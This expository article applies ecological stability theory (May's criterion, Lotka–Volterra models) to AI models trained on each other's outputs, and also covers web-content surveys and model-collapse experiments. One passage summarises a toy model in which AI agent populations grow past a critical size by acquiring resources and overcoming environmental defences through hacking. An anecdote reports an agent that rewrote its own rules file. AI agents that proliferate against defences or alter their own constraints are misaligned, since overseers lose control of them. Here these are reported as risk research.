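# Stability and selection in populations of AI models that learn from each other's outputs

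## How AI models come to feed on each other's outputs

A model population is a set of AI models in use over the same period, linked because some of them learn from or act on what others produce. Until about 2022, language models learned almost entirely from text that people had written, so the term would hardly have fitted them. Since then, new models have also learned from large amounts of machine-generated text, labels and judgements, and a fault or habit in one model can reach others whose developers never chose to copy it. Ecologists have studied a similar problem for decades. They ask when a community of interacting species recovers from a disturbance, when a new species can establish itself, and how far the effects of losing one species spread through a food chain. Their results yield predictions about AI models, but whether those predictions hold depends first on how the models are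 connected.

### Training and sampling

A language model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in text split into short units, called tokens, and gives a probability for every possible next token. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a developer runs the model over a very large collection of text and, at each position, adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that came next. Formally, pretraining lowers the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens) over the collection. This formula is the same whether a person or another model wrote the text. The resulting model is called the base model.

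Developers then train the base model further on much smaller datasets. Some contain example answers for the model to imitate. Others contain scores that people, other models or automatic checks gave the model's own answers, and training adjusts the weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

To produce text, a program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. The output is a finite sample, so something that a model produces once in a million passages will probably be missing from a batch of a thousand. A second model that learns only from that batch gets no evidence that it exists. This is one cause of model collapse, the loss of quality or variety in models trained repeatedly on synthetic data (training data produced by a model rather than by people or measurement).

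### Five channels

The web is the least deliberate way for one model's outputs to reach another. People publish what a chatbot wrote, a crawler collects the page, and a developer trains on the crawl without knowing which model wrote what. Much of this text passes through Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that has scanned the public web since 2008. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the training data of the most widely used language models includes filtered text from the archive.

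In distillation, a developer deliberately trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In March 2023 a group at Stanford University made Alpaca by training a small model from Meta on about 52,000 instructions and answers collected from an OpenAI model. The practice has since become routine. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) cites documented cases in which synthetic data made up over 98 percent of the material for alignment, the further training that shapes how a model behaves. American firms accuse Chinese rivals of distilling their models without permission.

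A third channel is copying a model's weights instead of training on its text. Anyone who has the weights of an open model can continue training from them, so the new model starts with everything the old one had learned. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped the descendants of one base model, IBM's Granite 3.1, and found 146 publicly listed derivatives.

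Models also grade and filter training data. In 2024 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, used Meta's Llama 3 to build a training set named FineWeb-Edu. It had Llama 3 score a sample of web pages for educational value, trained a small classifier to reproduce the scores, and removed every page that the classifier scored below a cut-off. Llama 3's scores therefore affect what the next model learns even if Llama 3 wrote none of the text, which makes its influence hard to see in the finished data.

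The last channel operates while models are running. An agent is a model that a program runs in a loop, with tools and often a stored memory, to carry out tasks. What one agent writes can become another's input within seconds. *Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026) describes a subagent, started by a main agent for one job, that browsed a social platform for AI agents and wrote a response to other agents' posts about changes in their identity files. Such messages don't change the models' weights, so their influence ends with the session unless something stores it, but storage is common. Jeong also describes an agent whose file of behavioural rules changed 14 times in 30 days; the agent made 12 of the changes itself. Both stories are anecdotes, and an agent's account of its own experience is weak evidence of anything beyond the text it produced.

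Researchers can draw some of these links as an interaction graph, with an arrow from each model or data source to every model trained on its output. Web text, distillation and grading all produce arrows. Inherited weights and live messages also connect models but produce no arrows, and an analyst who looks only at training data will miss these connections.

### How much of the web is machine-written

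Outsiders can measure the web best of the five channels because the Common Crawl archive is open. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study published in August, drew 10,000 English-language pages at random from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. It used Open Pangram, a freely available detector, to score each page from 0 (human) to 1 (machine). The study counted pages scoring 0.2 or above, which made up 10 percent of pages in July 2026 and 35 percent of pages dated after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. However, only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a date in their code, and those pages are not a random sample of the web.

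The study includes two checks on the detector. In the first, Open Pangram flagged about 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT, and almost all of those flags must be false. In the second, Pew Research Center ran 62,370 pages through Pangram 3.3, the same company's commercial detector, and the two agreed on 96 percent of them. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most pages are human-written and any two decent detectors will agree on most of them (Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement, was 0.61). Pew had also chosen the 0.2 cut-off to make the two detectors' results match more closely, and detectors from one company may make the same mistakes. When Visokay and colleagues compared Open Pangram with the newer Pangram 4 on a set of known machine-written texts, Pangram 4 missed 36 percent of the texts that the open version had missed but only 4 percent of those the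 open version had caught. The detectors thus come close to a monoculture, a population whose members are so alike that they tend to fail in the same way.

Visokay and colleagues used the same archive and the same open detector on 5.1 million pages in all languages, and arrived at a much higher figure. For August 2026 they estimate that 24 percent of pages with a reasonable amount of text contained AI-generated or AI-edited writing. The share was 33 percent for English-only pages and 17 percent for pages with no English. Unlike Pew, they correct for the detector's errors. The simplest correction of this sort is

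true share = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

where f is the false-positive rate, the fraction of human-written pages that the detector flags, and s is its sensitivity, the fraction of machine-written pages that it catches. Their own model is a more elaborate relative of this formula. It estimates f from 30 crawls that predate 2022, separately for different kinds of page, and s from collections of text whose origin is known.

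Pew's figure for English is a third of Visokay and colleagues' figure. Open Pangram caught about 72 percent of fully machine-written English text from outside its training data. With that sensitivity and Pew's false-positive rate of 1 percent, Pew's 10 percent becomes (0.10 − 0.01) / (0.72 − 0.01), or about 13 percent, so misses at that rate explain little of the gap. The rest probably comes from the cut-off and the choice of pages. Visokay and colleagues' setting flagged 4.5 percent of English-only pages from before 2022, which suggests that their cut-off was looser than Pew's and may also catch more lightly edited pages. They also left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text.

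Their margin of error, 22.9 to 24.4 percent for all languages, is too narrow to trust. They added a second detector, Binoculars, for English pages, but in the fitted model it flagged human and machine-written pages at nearly the same rate, so the estimate depends almost entirely on Open Pangram. On non-English text, Open Pangram caught only 36 percent of the machine-written samples. Together, the two studies support little more than a range of roughly 10 to 33 percent for English pages in mid-2026. The share is rising in both studies. Visokay and colleagues estimate that it rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and has risen by 8.1 points a year since then.

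Estimates for newly published text are higher. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled English pages by the month in which the Internet Archive first saved them. The share they classified as AI-generated or AI-assisted reached about 35 percent by mid-2025. They chose the commercial detector Pangram v3 after testing four detectors. In those tests it made no errors on texts longer than 50 words, though it failed to recognise the output of two old OpenAI models. Pew describes its own 35 percent as broadly in line with this result, but Pew's figure covers everything dated since late 2022 that was still online in July 2026, not just new pages in mid-2025.

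The highest estimate comes from the marketing agency Graphite, whose *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (May 2026) averages the results of three detectors on 55,400 English articles and listicles. About half of new articles were mainly machine-written, a share that had barely changed since early 2025. Each detector wrongly flagged fewer than 2 percent of articles from before ChatGPT, and on average the detectors missed fewer than 2 percent of articles that Graphite had generated itself. Those generated articles were easy to detect because no person had edited them. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) cautions that many articles now have both a human and a machine author, which makes any two-way split somewhat artificial.

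The share of all pages can rise while the share of new articles stays flat, because new pages keep diluting the old ones. This dilution does not explain why the rise has sped up, but where the growth occurred may help explain it. In Visokay and colleagues' data, almost four-fifths of the increase since 2021 came from the least-linked sites, such as those of small businesses, local organisations and individuals, and many of their pages are not articles.

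Detector error also depends on which people wrote the text. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) describes a test by Weixin Liang and colleagues in which seven older detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3 percent of 91 English essays by non-native speakers as machine-written. Web crawls also miss much of social media. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) collects estimates that around 2.5 percent of Reddit posts between January 2022 and July 2024 were machine-written, well below the figures for the open web.

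The character of machine-written text may matter as much to later models as its quantity. Dolezal and colleagues found that machine-written pages were more similar to one another in meaning than human pages were, with an average similarity score 33 percent higher. They found no significant sign that writing style had narrowed or that factual errors had become more common as the machine-written share rose. Some habits are spreading, though. In the Pew sample, the frequency of em dashes on pages published since ChatGPT's release rose from 5.8 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 11.2 in early 2026. Models use them often, and part of the increase may come from people who have picked up the style.

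None of these percentages measures the share of synthetic text in any model's training data, because developers filter and weight a crawl before they use it. A filter that favours well-linked sites would cut the share considerably, because Visokay and colleagues estimate it at 11.6 percent on the most central sites and 27.5 percent on the least central.

### The ecological reading

Several groups have proposed studying AI models with the tools of biology. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues introduced "ecosystem graphs" to map dependencies among models and datasets. Laufer and colleagues called for an evolutionary biology of machine learning models. Gilestro compiled a dictionary that translates terms from population genetics for use with models, and ecological terms need a similar translation.

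| In ecology | Among AI models | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Species | A model family: a base model and everything developers derive from it | Distillation carries traits across families |
| Abundance | A family's share of use, or its share of training text | The two can differ widely |
| Resource | Training text; also users, money and computing power | Reading a text does not use it up |
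| Reproduction | Training a new model from an older one's weights or outputs | A parent need not still be in service |
| Mutation | Change through further training or through chance in sampling | Developers aim for most of the change |
| Death | Withdrawal from service | Stored weights and old text can return |

A model family's abundance can mean either its share of use, which is the fraction of all requests that go to it, or its share of training text, which is the fraction of a later model's training data that it wrote. These can differ widely. A model that programmers consult in private may have a large share of use but leave little text on the public web, while a cheap model used to fill marketing sites may leave a lot of text there despite a small share of use. Share of training text is the better measure for studying what new models learn, and share of use is better for studying which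 models people rely on or how many people a failure affects.

The meaning of "population" also varies. In Gilestro's basic model, the individuals are training samples, and the population is the batch of samples from which a single new model learns. Results about that population describe variety within one lineage (a chain of models in which each learns from data the previous one produced), and they may not apply to a market of competing model families.

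Three differences from living communities limit what ecology can predict. The most obvious is that a thousand developers can train on the same Common Crawl snapshot without using it up. Grass that one animal eats is gone for the next, and much ecological theory of competition starts from that fact. Forecasters who speak of human text "running out" mean that developers will have used all of it, leaving no fresh supply. Model families do compete, but for users, money and computing power. They change the composition of their shared text by adding to it.

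A copied model inherits whatever its predecessor acquired in training, and a distilled student may inherit much of it too, whereas animals mostly do not pass on the changes their bodies undergo in life. Models can therefore change quickly and in one direction over generations. Laufer and colleagues found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent, which is the opposite of what slow, random mutation would produce. They measured resemblance using descriptive labels such as licence, language and task, so the finding is evidence about what developers declare about their models, not about how the models behave.

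Finally, people choose what is built. A laboratory decides which outputs to keep, how much real data (training data from people or the world) to add and which models to retire, and it can change these decisions when a result looks bad. This is closer to breeding livestock than to natural selection. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) states that selection theory fails for lineages of models when a model's success depends strongly on which others are present, when the conditions of use change quickly, or when engineers alter the goal itself. Commercial language models probably meet all three conditions at times. The theory should fit better in small experimental populations, where a researcher can hold the goal and the surroundings fixed.

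## Robert May's result on large random communities, and what it says about AI models

In the 1950s most ecologists came to believe that complex communities were more stable than simple ones. *The feasibility of equilibria in large ecosystems* (Dougoud, Vinckenbosch and colleagues, 2018) traces the belief to Robert MacArthur, who thought that stability rose with the number of paths by which energy can move up a food web, and to Charles Elton, who pointed out that mathematical models of one predator and one prey fluctuate a great deal. In 1972 Robert May, a physicist who had turned to ecology, showed the opposite for communities put together at random. Beyond a certain number of species, or a certain number or strength of links between them, these communities almost never recover from even a tiny disturbance.

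May's argument requires only a set of quantities that affect one another. It does not depend on evolution or on anyone's goals, so doubts about whether selection theory fits AI models do not count against it. Allesina and Tang (2011) note in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* that criteria of this kind hold for any system of differential equations at equilibrium. Whether AI models form such a system depends on what one measures about them.

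### Local stability

A community is at equilibrium when the abundance of every species stays constant. The equilibrium is locally stable if the community returns to it after any small enough disturbance, such as the death of a few animals. If it is unstable, even a tiny disturbance grows.

To find out which is the case, write z_i for the amount by which species i is above or below its equilibrium. While these deviations are small, their rates of change are close to linear:

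dz_i/dt = M_i1 z_1 + M_i2 z_2 + … + M_iS z_S

where S is the number of species. M_ij is the effect of a small rise in species j on the growth of species i. M_ii is the effect of species i on itself, which is normally negative because a species above its equilibrium runs short of food or space. May gave every species the same value, M_ii = −d. The number d measures self-regulation, the tendency of a population to return to its own equilibrium while the others stay fixed. The whole table of numbers M is the community matrix.

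Any disturbance is a sum of patterns, each of which grows or shrinks over time as e^(λt), where λ is an eigenvalue of the matrix. If an eigenvalue is complex, its real part is the rate of growth and its imaginary part makes the pattern oscillate. The equilibrium is stable if every eigenvalue has a negative real part. One positive real part makes it unstable, because almost any disturbance contains a little of the growing pattern.

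For example, suppose two species each have d = 1 and each raises the other's growth by a. If both start slightly above equilibrium by the same amount, self-regulation contributes −1 to the growth rate of each deviation and the other species contributes a, so the eigenvalue for this pattern is a − 1. If one starts above equilibrium and the other starts the same amount below, the eigenvalue is −a − 1. Both patterns die away when a = 0.5, but when a = 1.2 the first pattern grows, although either species would be stable alone.

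### May's criterion

A community of 100 species has 9,900 possible interactions, far too many to measure, so May drew them at random. Altieri (2025) explains in *Les Houches Lectures on Theoretical Ecology* that this reduces the unknowns for S species from about S² to a few statistics. Each interaction M_ij is nonzero with probability C, the connectance, which is the fraction of possible pairs that interact. The nonzero values come from a distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

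Stone (2018), in *The feasibility and stability of large complex biological networks*, retraces the derivation. Without interactions, every eigenvalue equals −d and the community is stable at any size. Interactions scatter the eigenvalues around that point. A rough way to see how far is to add up what one species receives from the others. About SC of them affect it, each with a random sign, so the effects partly cancel and their total has a typical size of σ√(SC), just as a walker who takes n random steps ends up about √n steps from the start. A theorem about random matrices, the circular law, makes this exact for large S: the eigenvalues spread evenly over a disc in the complex plane, centred on −d, with radius σ√(SC). The rightmost point of the disc is at σ√(SC) − d. The community is therefore stable when

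σ√(SC) < d

With C = 0.1, σ = 0.2 and d = 1, the limit is 250 species. A community of 100 species has a σ√(SC) of 0.63 and is stable. With 300 species, σ√(SC) is 1.10 and the community is unstable, even though each species regulates itself just as strongly and each pair interacts no more strongly. Stone's simulations show that the change from almost always stable to almost never stable gets sharper as the number of species rises.

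A stable community can amplify a disturbance before recovering from it. According to *Reactivity of complex communities can be more important than stability*, this can happen in a random community when σ√(2SC) exceeds d, which in the example means more than 125 species. Between 125 and 250 species, every small disturbance eventually dies out, but some grow first. For AI models, which developers often replace within a year or so, the early growth could matter more than the eventual recovery.

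### Effects that reinforce each other

May's random draws make the effect of species i on species j independent of the effect of j on i. In nature the two effects are usually related. When prey become more common, their predators increase and reduce the number of prey. Allesina and Tang showed that if the two effects in a pair have correlation ρ, the disc of eigenvalues becomes an ellipse that extends σ√(SC)(1 + ρ) to the right of its centre. For predators and prey with normally distributed strengths, ρ is −2/π, or about −0.64, so σ√(SC) can rise to 2.75d before the community becomes unstable. If the two effects in each pair instead share a sign, with half the pairs helping each other and half harming each other, ρ is +0.64 and the limit falls to 0.61d.

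Chen, Wang and Liu (2023) review these criteria in *Stability of Ecological Systems*. With the values used above (C = 0.1, σ = 0.2, d = 1), the formulas give very different limits on size.

| Type of interaction | Signs of the two effects | Largest stable number of species |
|---|---|---|
| Mutualism | Both positive | 63 |
| Mixture of mutualism and competition | Both positive or both negative | 93 |
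| Competition | Both negative | 99 |
| Random | Any | About 250 |
| Predator and prey | Opposite | About 1,890 |

Mutualism has the lowest limit because its effects do not cancel. Let E be the average of all the interactions in the matrix, with missing links counted as zero. Now raise every species by the same small amount. Each species receives a push of (S − 1)E from the others and a pull of −d from itself, so the whole community moves together with an eigenvalue near

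(S − 1)E − d

With S = 100, E = 0.02 and d = 1, this eigenvalue is +0.98, and a shared deviation grows about 2.7-fold in each unit of time. Because the formula does not include the spread σ, a population whose members all push each other the same way is unstable whenever the combined push on each member, (S − 1)E, exceeds d, even if the strengths barely vary. With E = 0.02 and d = 1, this happens above 51 species. Quadrupling the number of species roughly quadruples the combined push but only doubles the radius of May's disc. A negative E moves the extra eigenvalue to the left, where it does not cause instability.

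### A test on 116 food webs

Complex communities such as rainforests and coral reefs exist, so real communities must differ from May's random ones in some way. Jacquet, Moritz and colleagues (2016), in *No complexity–stability relationship in empirical ecosystems*, looked for the difference in 116 published food webs from seas, fresh water and land. This was the largest dataset anyone had used to test May's prediction. Each web was a model built with Ecopath, a fisheries management tool that balances what each group of species eats, produces and loses. Jacquet and colleagues turned each web into a community matrix. They had no data on self-regulation, so they set it to zero and measured stability by the rightmost eigenvalue, which indicates how much self-regulation a web would need to be stable.

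Neither the number of species nor the connectance had any detectable relation to this measure. May's combined quantity σ√(SC) was related to it but explained only 4 percent of the variation, so the "no" in the paper's title is slightly too strong. The researchers then shuffled the webs to destroy particular features while keeping S, C and σ unchanged. In fully randomised webs, σ√(SC) explained 66 percent of the variation, and the slope was more than 60 times as steep. May's mathematics thus describes random communities well, and real food webs differ from its predictions because of features that randomisation removes.

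Most of the protection came from real food webs' mix of many weak links and a few strong ones. Replacing this mix with a normal distribution of link strengths brought the share of variation explained back to 65 percent. Removing the correlation between a predator's effect on its prey and the prey's effect on the predator raised the share to only 20 percent. Who eats whom mattered much less. Larger and better-connected webs also tended to have a smaller σ, which limited their total complexity.

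The result on weak links conflicts with theory. Allesina and Tang had calculated that, at a given σ, having mostly weak interactions makes predator–prey communities less stable, because it weakens the pairing that helps stabilize them. Jacquet and colleagues attributed the conflict mainly to size. Their webs had between 6 and 54 species, while the theory is exact only for very large matrices, and in some of the small webs a group of just two to five species produced the extreme eigenvalue. The same limitation may apply to AI, where the number of major model families is also small.

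The missing data on self-regulation are a more serious limitation of the test. Complex webs might need no more self-regulation than simple ones and still not have enough to be stable. Chen and colleagues report that György Barabás and others found real food webs were stable only when most of their species regulated themselves strongly. Jacquet and colleagues did try adding self-regulation in proportion to each species' biomass, and complexity still made no difference to stability.

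Large communities may be able to stay stable without special structure. Mazzarisi and Smerlak (2024), in *Complexity-stability relationships in competitive disordered dynamical systems*, kept the interactions random but changed the growth law. May's conclusion held when a species' effect on itself grew faster with its density than the effects between species did, but in the opposite case adding species made the community more stable. They studied only competition, so the result does not carry over to populations whose members reinforce each other.

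### Beyond the threshold

May took it for granted that there was an equilibrium to disturb. An ecological equilibrium makes sense only if it is feasible, meaning that every species has a positive abundance, and a large set of random interactions rarely allows this. Dougoud and colleagues studied the question with the Lotka–Volterra equations, the standard model in which each species' growth rate per head changes in proportion to the abundance of the others. Writing k for σ√(SC), and choosing the growth rates most favourable to survival, they found that the chance of a feasible equilibrium is approximately

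Φ(√(d² − k²) / k)^S

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For the 100-species example, which passed May's test at 0.63, this comes to about 1 in 120,000. Where a feasible equilibrium does exist, May's criterion still correctly describes its stability. Stone reached a similar conclusion: feasible communities turn up only when σ√(SC) is well below the threshold, and those that do turn up are nearly always stable. A large random community is therefore likely to lose members long before it reaches May's limit.

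A community can lose many of its members and still settle into a stable state. Cui, Marsland and Mehta (2019), in *Diverse communities behave like typical random ecosystems*, simulated 100 species that each lived on its own resource, then let them consume one another's resources at random. Nearly all survived until the strength of this random consumption reached 0.7 on a scale where May's threshold is 1. Between 0.7 and 1, about half died out. The rest settled into a new state that stayed stable however strong the random consumption became. Cui and colleagues interpret May's threshold as a limit on engineering, because small uncertainties about each interaction add up until they outweigh the design, and nobody can predict which members will remain.

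What happens after a community loses stability depends on the signs of the interactions between species. Rohr, Bersier and Arditi (2025), in *Will a large complex model ecosystem be viable?*, simulated this with a ceiling on each species' abundance. When interactions had mixed signs, some species died out, but larger starting communities left more survivors. When all were negative, the number of survivors never rose above about 60 to 70. When all were positive, every species survived in about half the runs, and almost all died in the other half. This happens because the species depend on each other. In a two-species version, a small increase in abundance sends both towards the ceiling and a small decrease sends both to extinction.

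*Many-species ecological fluctuations as a jump process from the brink of extinction* (2023) describes two phases of diverse communities, one in which species abundances reach a fixed point and another in which they fluctuate indefinitely. Experimenters have seen both in laboratory communities of microbes.

Several ecologists argue that mutualism is more stable than the table suggests. Stone notes that, in Lotka–Volterra models where species can grow without help, every feasible mutualistic community is stable. In the simulations of *The stability of mutualism*, adding cooperative links to communities of exploiters moved the eigenvalues further to the stable side. *Mutualism provides a basis for biodiversity in eco-evolutionary community assembly* reports the same for simulated communities that assembled gradually. These results disagree with the table less than they seem to, because in Lotka–Volterra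 models a species regulates itself more strongly the more abundant it is. Partners that raise its abundance therefore also raise its d, whereas the formula (S − 1)E − d keeps d constant. Even in Stone's models, no feasible equilibrium exists if mutual help becomes too strong.

### From species to models

May's equations describe abundances. For studying how AI models learn from each other's outputs, a better variable is how common a trait is in each model family, such as the fraction of the family's answers that contain a certain error. Each family's share of use is another option, but it would describe competition for users rather than learning. With error rates as the variable, M_ij is the change in family i's error rate, after its next round of training, for a small change in family j's. Self-regulation is the pull back towards family i's usual rate that comes from real data and its developers'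 corrections. The conclusions below depend on this translation and are not measurements of AI models.

On this reading, most of the effects should be positive, since a student that imitates a teacher moves in the teacher's direction. The opposite-signed pairs that let food webs grow large should be rare, because one family would have to copy another's habit while the other moved away from it. That might happen if a developer filtered out text that resembled a rival's. Similar models probably also respond to the same data in similar ways, which would keep σ small compared with E. The eigenvalue for shared deviations is therefore more relevant to AI models than May's original disc, and at first sight it is more worrying.

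However, E should shrink as the population grows. Suppose each new version of a family learns from a mix of text in which a share s is synthetic and comes from the other families, and reproduces the mix's error rate exactly. If every family's error rate rises slightly, the next versions' error rates will be above normal by s times that increase. With one round of training as the unit of time, this corresponds to d = 1 and (S − 1)E = s, so the eigenvalue is s − 1, which is negative whenever the mix contains any real data. Adding families does not change the eigenvalue, because they divide the same share s among themselves. With 101 families and half the data synthetic, E is only 0.005.

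In this simple model, a shared fault can grow only if training exaggerates it. If each pass multiplies the synthetic data's contribution by g, the eigenvalue becomes gs − 1. When half the data is synthetic, g must therefore exceed 2 for the fault to grow. Copying alone would not amplify the fault that much, but graders that favour it might.

Dougoud and colleagues found a similar dilution effect in ecology. When each interaction weakens faster than 1/√(SC) as the number of links grows, communities of any size satisfy May's criterion. Whether they are feasible then depends on the average interaction and the growth rates, not on the number of species. When a model trains on a fixed amount of data, each source's influence falls roughly as 1/(SC), which is much faster than 1/√(SC).

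The dilution disappears when an extra member adds influence without reducing that of the others, as is plausibly the case for agents that help each other while running. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) models a population that grows when agents succeed in obtaining resources and shrinks when the environment's defences remove them. When agents collaborate, their chance of success rises with their number, so the population grows once it exceeds a critical size, even if no individual agent becomes more capable. This resembles the all-positive communities of Rohr and colleagues, where the direction of the first push determined whether the community grew or went extinct. *Ecology of AI Agents* concludes that tests on small populations are not enough, and proposes deploying agents in gradually larger numbers while estimating the critical size. The capability part is a toy model of hacking, so the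 existence of a threshold is better supported than any particular value for it.

Microbes may be a closer parallel to AI models than wolves and deer are, because they release substances that other microbes feed on. Butler and O'Dwyer (2018), in *Stability criteria for complex microbial communities*, showed that if microbes only consume resources, any equilibrium with all species present is stable. If they also produce resources for one another, stability is no longer guaranteed. Language models have made a similar change, from only reading text to also writing text that other models read. The parallel is incomplete, because reading a text does not use it up.

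Random matrices also leave out the direction of the links. When influence runs only from teachers to students, the community matrix has no feedback loops, so its eigenvalues are the self-regulation terms and the population is stable however strong the links are. The teacher's faults still reach every student, but they do not return to the teacher amplified. The shape of the interaction graph can thus matter more than its connectance. A loop forms when students' text reaches the web and the teacher's successor trains on it. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance*, count the feedback loops that arise from training on synthetic data among the central challenges for policymakers.

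Two findings in the review by Chen and colleagues suggest that real model populations are less stable than a random one with the same S, C and σ. In communities with random interactions, an uneven distribution of links lowers stability, and distillation is very uneven, with a few popular teachers and many students. Time delays also tend to lower stability, and a web crawl may be months old before a model trained on it is released. Dividing a community into separate groups can make it slightly more stable, but mainly when the groups are of similar size and the average interaction is negative, so separate clusters of AI models probably wouldn't gain much stability.

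### Which numbers could be measured

*The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, npj Complexity, 2026) derives three indicators of AI risk from population and ecosystem models in theoretical ecology, and proposes them as an aid to governance. Calculating an indicator based on May's criterion would require S, C, σ and d, and also E if most effects are positive.

S is the easiest to measure, once someone decides which models count as separate species. The 146 public derivatives of IBM's Granite 3.1 that Laufer and colleagues found could be treated as 146 members of the population or as part of a single family. This choice affects the formulas' results, and counting near-copies as separate species would be misleading because their responses are not independent. Lists of public derivatives also leave out private models.

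Connectance is harder to estimate because many developers do not disclose their training data. It may also be uninformative, because if every developer trains on the same web crawls, nearly every family learns at least a little from every other, and C is close to 1 regardless of how strong the links are. The web surveys by Pew Research Center and by Visokay and colleagues put bounds on how much machine-written text is available to learn from, but they do not show how much training on that text changes a model.

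Measuring σ and E requires experiments. A researcher could raise the frequency of a trait in one model's outputs by a known amount, train a second model on them, and compare it with an otherwise identical model trained on the unaltered outputs. Repeating this for many pairs would give the average effect and its spread, and running each pair in both directions would give ρ. Testing every pair among 20 families would take 380 comparisons, but a random sample would be enough because the criterion uses only statistics. This is affordable with small models, but the strengths measured in them may not hold for the largest commercial models, whose training data are filtered far more. Adding a new family to an established population would be a further check.

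Self-regulation, d, may be the hardest parameter to measure. In the laboratory, researchers could disturb a single family, keep the others' outputs fixed and count the rounds of training it takes to return to normal. In a company, d also includes the effect of developers' decisions. They may remove a conspicuous fault in the next release, and they are likely to notice it sooner as it becomes more common, so d rises with the trait, as it does with abundance in the Lotka–Volterra models. If nobody detects the fault, only the real data in the training mix pushes the model back toward normal.

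## One lineage trained on its own outputs

In the simple model of the previous section, a fault changes at a rate of s − 1 per round of training, where s is the synthetic share of the training data. A lineage that learns only from its own outputs has s = 1, so the rate is zero. Training neither corrects nor amplifies errors, and chance errors accumulate from one generation to the next. Research on model collapse began with this case, and its best-known experiment appeared in Nature in July 2024.

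### The 2024 experiment

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) fine-tuned OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million weights released by Meta, on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The paper measured the model's quality by perplexity, which is e raised to the average of −log p(next token) on text held back from training. Fine-tuning lowered the perplexity from 115 to 34, meaning that the fine-tuned model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens.

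This model then wrote the training data for the next one. The researchers cut the original text into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model continue each block for another 64, and collected the continuations into a dataset as large as the original. They trained a second model on this dataset, had it write the data for a third, and continued for nine generations, testing each model on real Wikipedia text. They ran the chain five times. When they kept none of the original data, perplexity got worse by 20 to 28 points. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the first model wrote a flawed but relevant passage about architecture, while the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

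In a second version, each generation also trained on a random 10 percent of the original data, and performance fell only slightly. These models also made ten passes over their data instead of five, so the original data were not the only difference. Still, the result suggested that keeping some original data could limit the decline, and most later work has examined that remedy.

### Random loss of rare items

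Even a perfect learner would lose rare items in such a chain, because every sample is finite. Imagine a model that simply reproduces the frequencies in its training sample. An item with probability 0.001 is missing from a sample of 1,000 with probability

(1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 0.37

and once it is missing, no later model can produce it. If it does appear, it may appear once or three times, and the next model takes that new frequency as the truth. The chance that the item has vanished rises to about 0.53 after two generations, 0.73 after five and 0.84 after ten. An item ten times as common will almost certainly be in the first sample, yet it has roughly an 18 percent chance of vanishing within ten generations.

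Biologists call the same process genetic drift. Some individuals happen to leave more offspring than others, so gene variants become more or less common by luck, and small populations lose variety fastest. In the standard model, Wright–Fisher, each generation is a random sample, with replacement, of the one before. The chance that a variant with no advantage eventually takes over the population equals its starting frequency. *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025) derives the same rule for a model that learns only from its own samples. An item that starts at a frequency of 0.001 has a one in a thousand chance of becoming the lineage's only output, and otherwise it disappears.

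Continuous quantities lose their spread in a similar way. Suppose each model is a Gaussian (a bell curve) fitted by maximum likelihood to n numbers drawn from the previous model. The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. The numbers tend to lie slightly closer to that mean than to the previous model's mean, so on average the new model keeps a fraction 1 − 1/n of the old variance. After t generations, the average fraction remaining is (1 − 1/n)^t. With n = 100, half the variance is gone after 69 generations on average, and with n = 1,000 after 693.

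Dividing by n − 1 instead of n when estimating the variance stops it from shrinking on average. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. It shrinks in most chains, while a few chains with very large variances keep the average from falling.

Rare items disappear long before the output collapses to a single item. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) finds that the time to forget a word grows roughly in proportion to the number of times it occurred in the original corpus. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, estimate that collapse to a single item takes a number of generations proportional to D × H, where D is the size of each sample and H is the entropy (a measure of variety) of the original distribution. This estimate is too high when there are many different items, because the whole sample descends from one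 original item after about 2D generations on average, whatever the entropy. With D in the trillions, the difference hardly matters. But an item that occurs once in the training data has a 37 percent chance of vanishing at the first step, however large D is.

Language models differ from this counting model in two ways. They give some probability to phrases they have never seen, so a lost phrase can come back. Developers also rarely draw exact samples from them. Shumailov and colleagues, for example, used beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so leaves out unusual text systematically rather than by chance.

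Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, separated such biases from drift. They had Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, answer 3,000 trivia questions, fine-tuned it on its own answers and repeated this for five rounds. If the answers y are exact samples from the model's own distribution p, the average training update is zero:

Σ p(y) ∇log p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇1 = 0

where ∇ is the change with respect to the weights. Training on one's own outputs therefore has no preferred direction, just as drift has none. The standard version of the experiment departed from this ideal twice. It trained on every answer twice, and its sampling method cut off the least likely tokens, those in roughly the last 5 percent of probability. The entropy of the model's answers fell by 60 percent in four rounds. When Sumit and colleagues sampled exactly and trained on each answer once, entropy stayed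 flat, although they ran this version only once. Training twice on the same answers did more of the damage than cutting off unlikely tokens.

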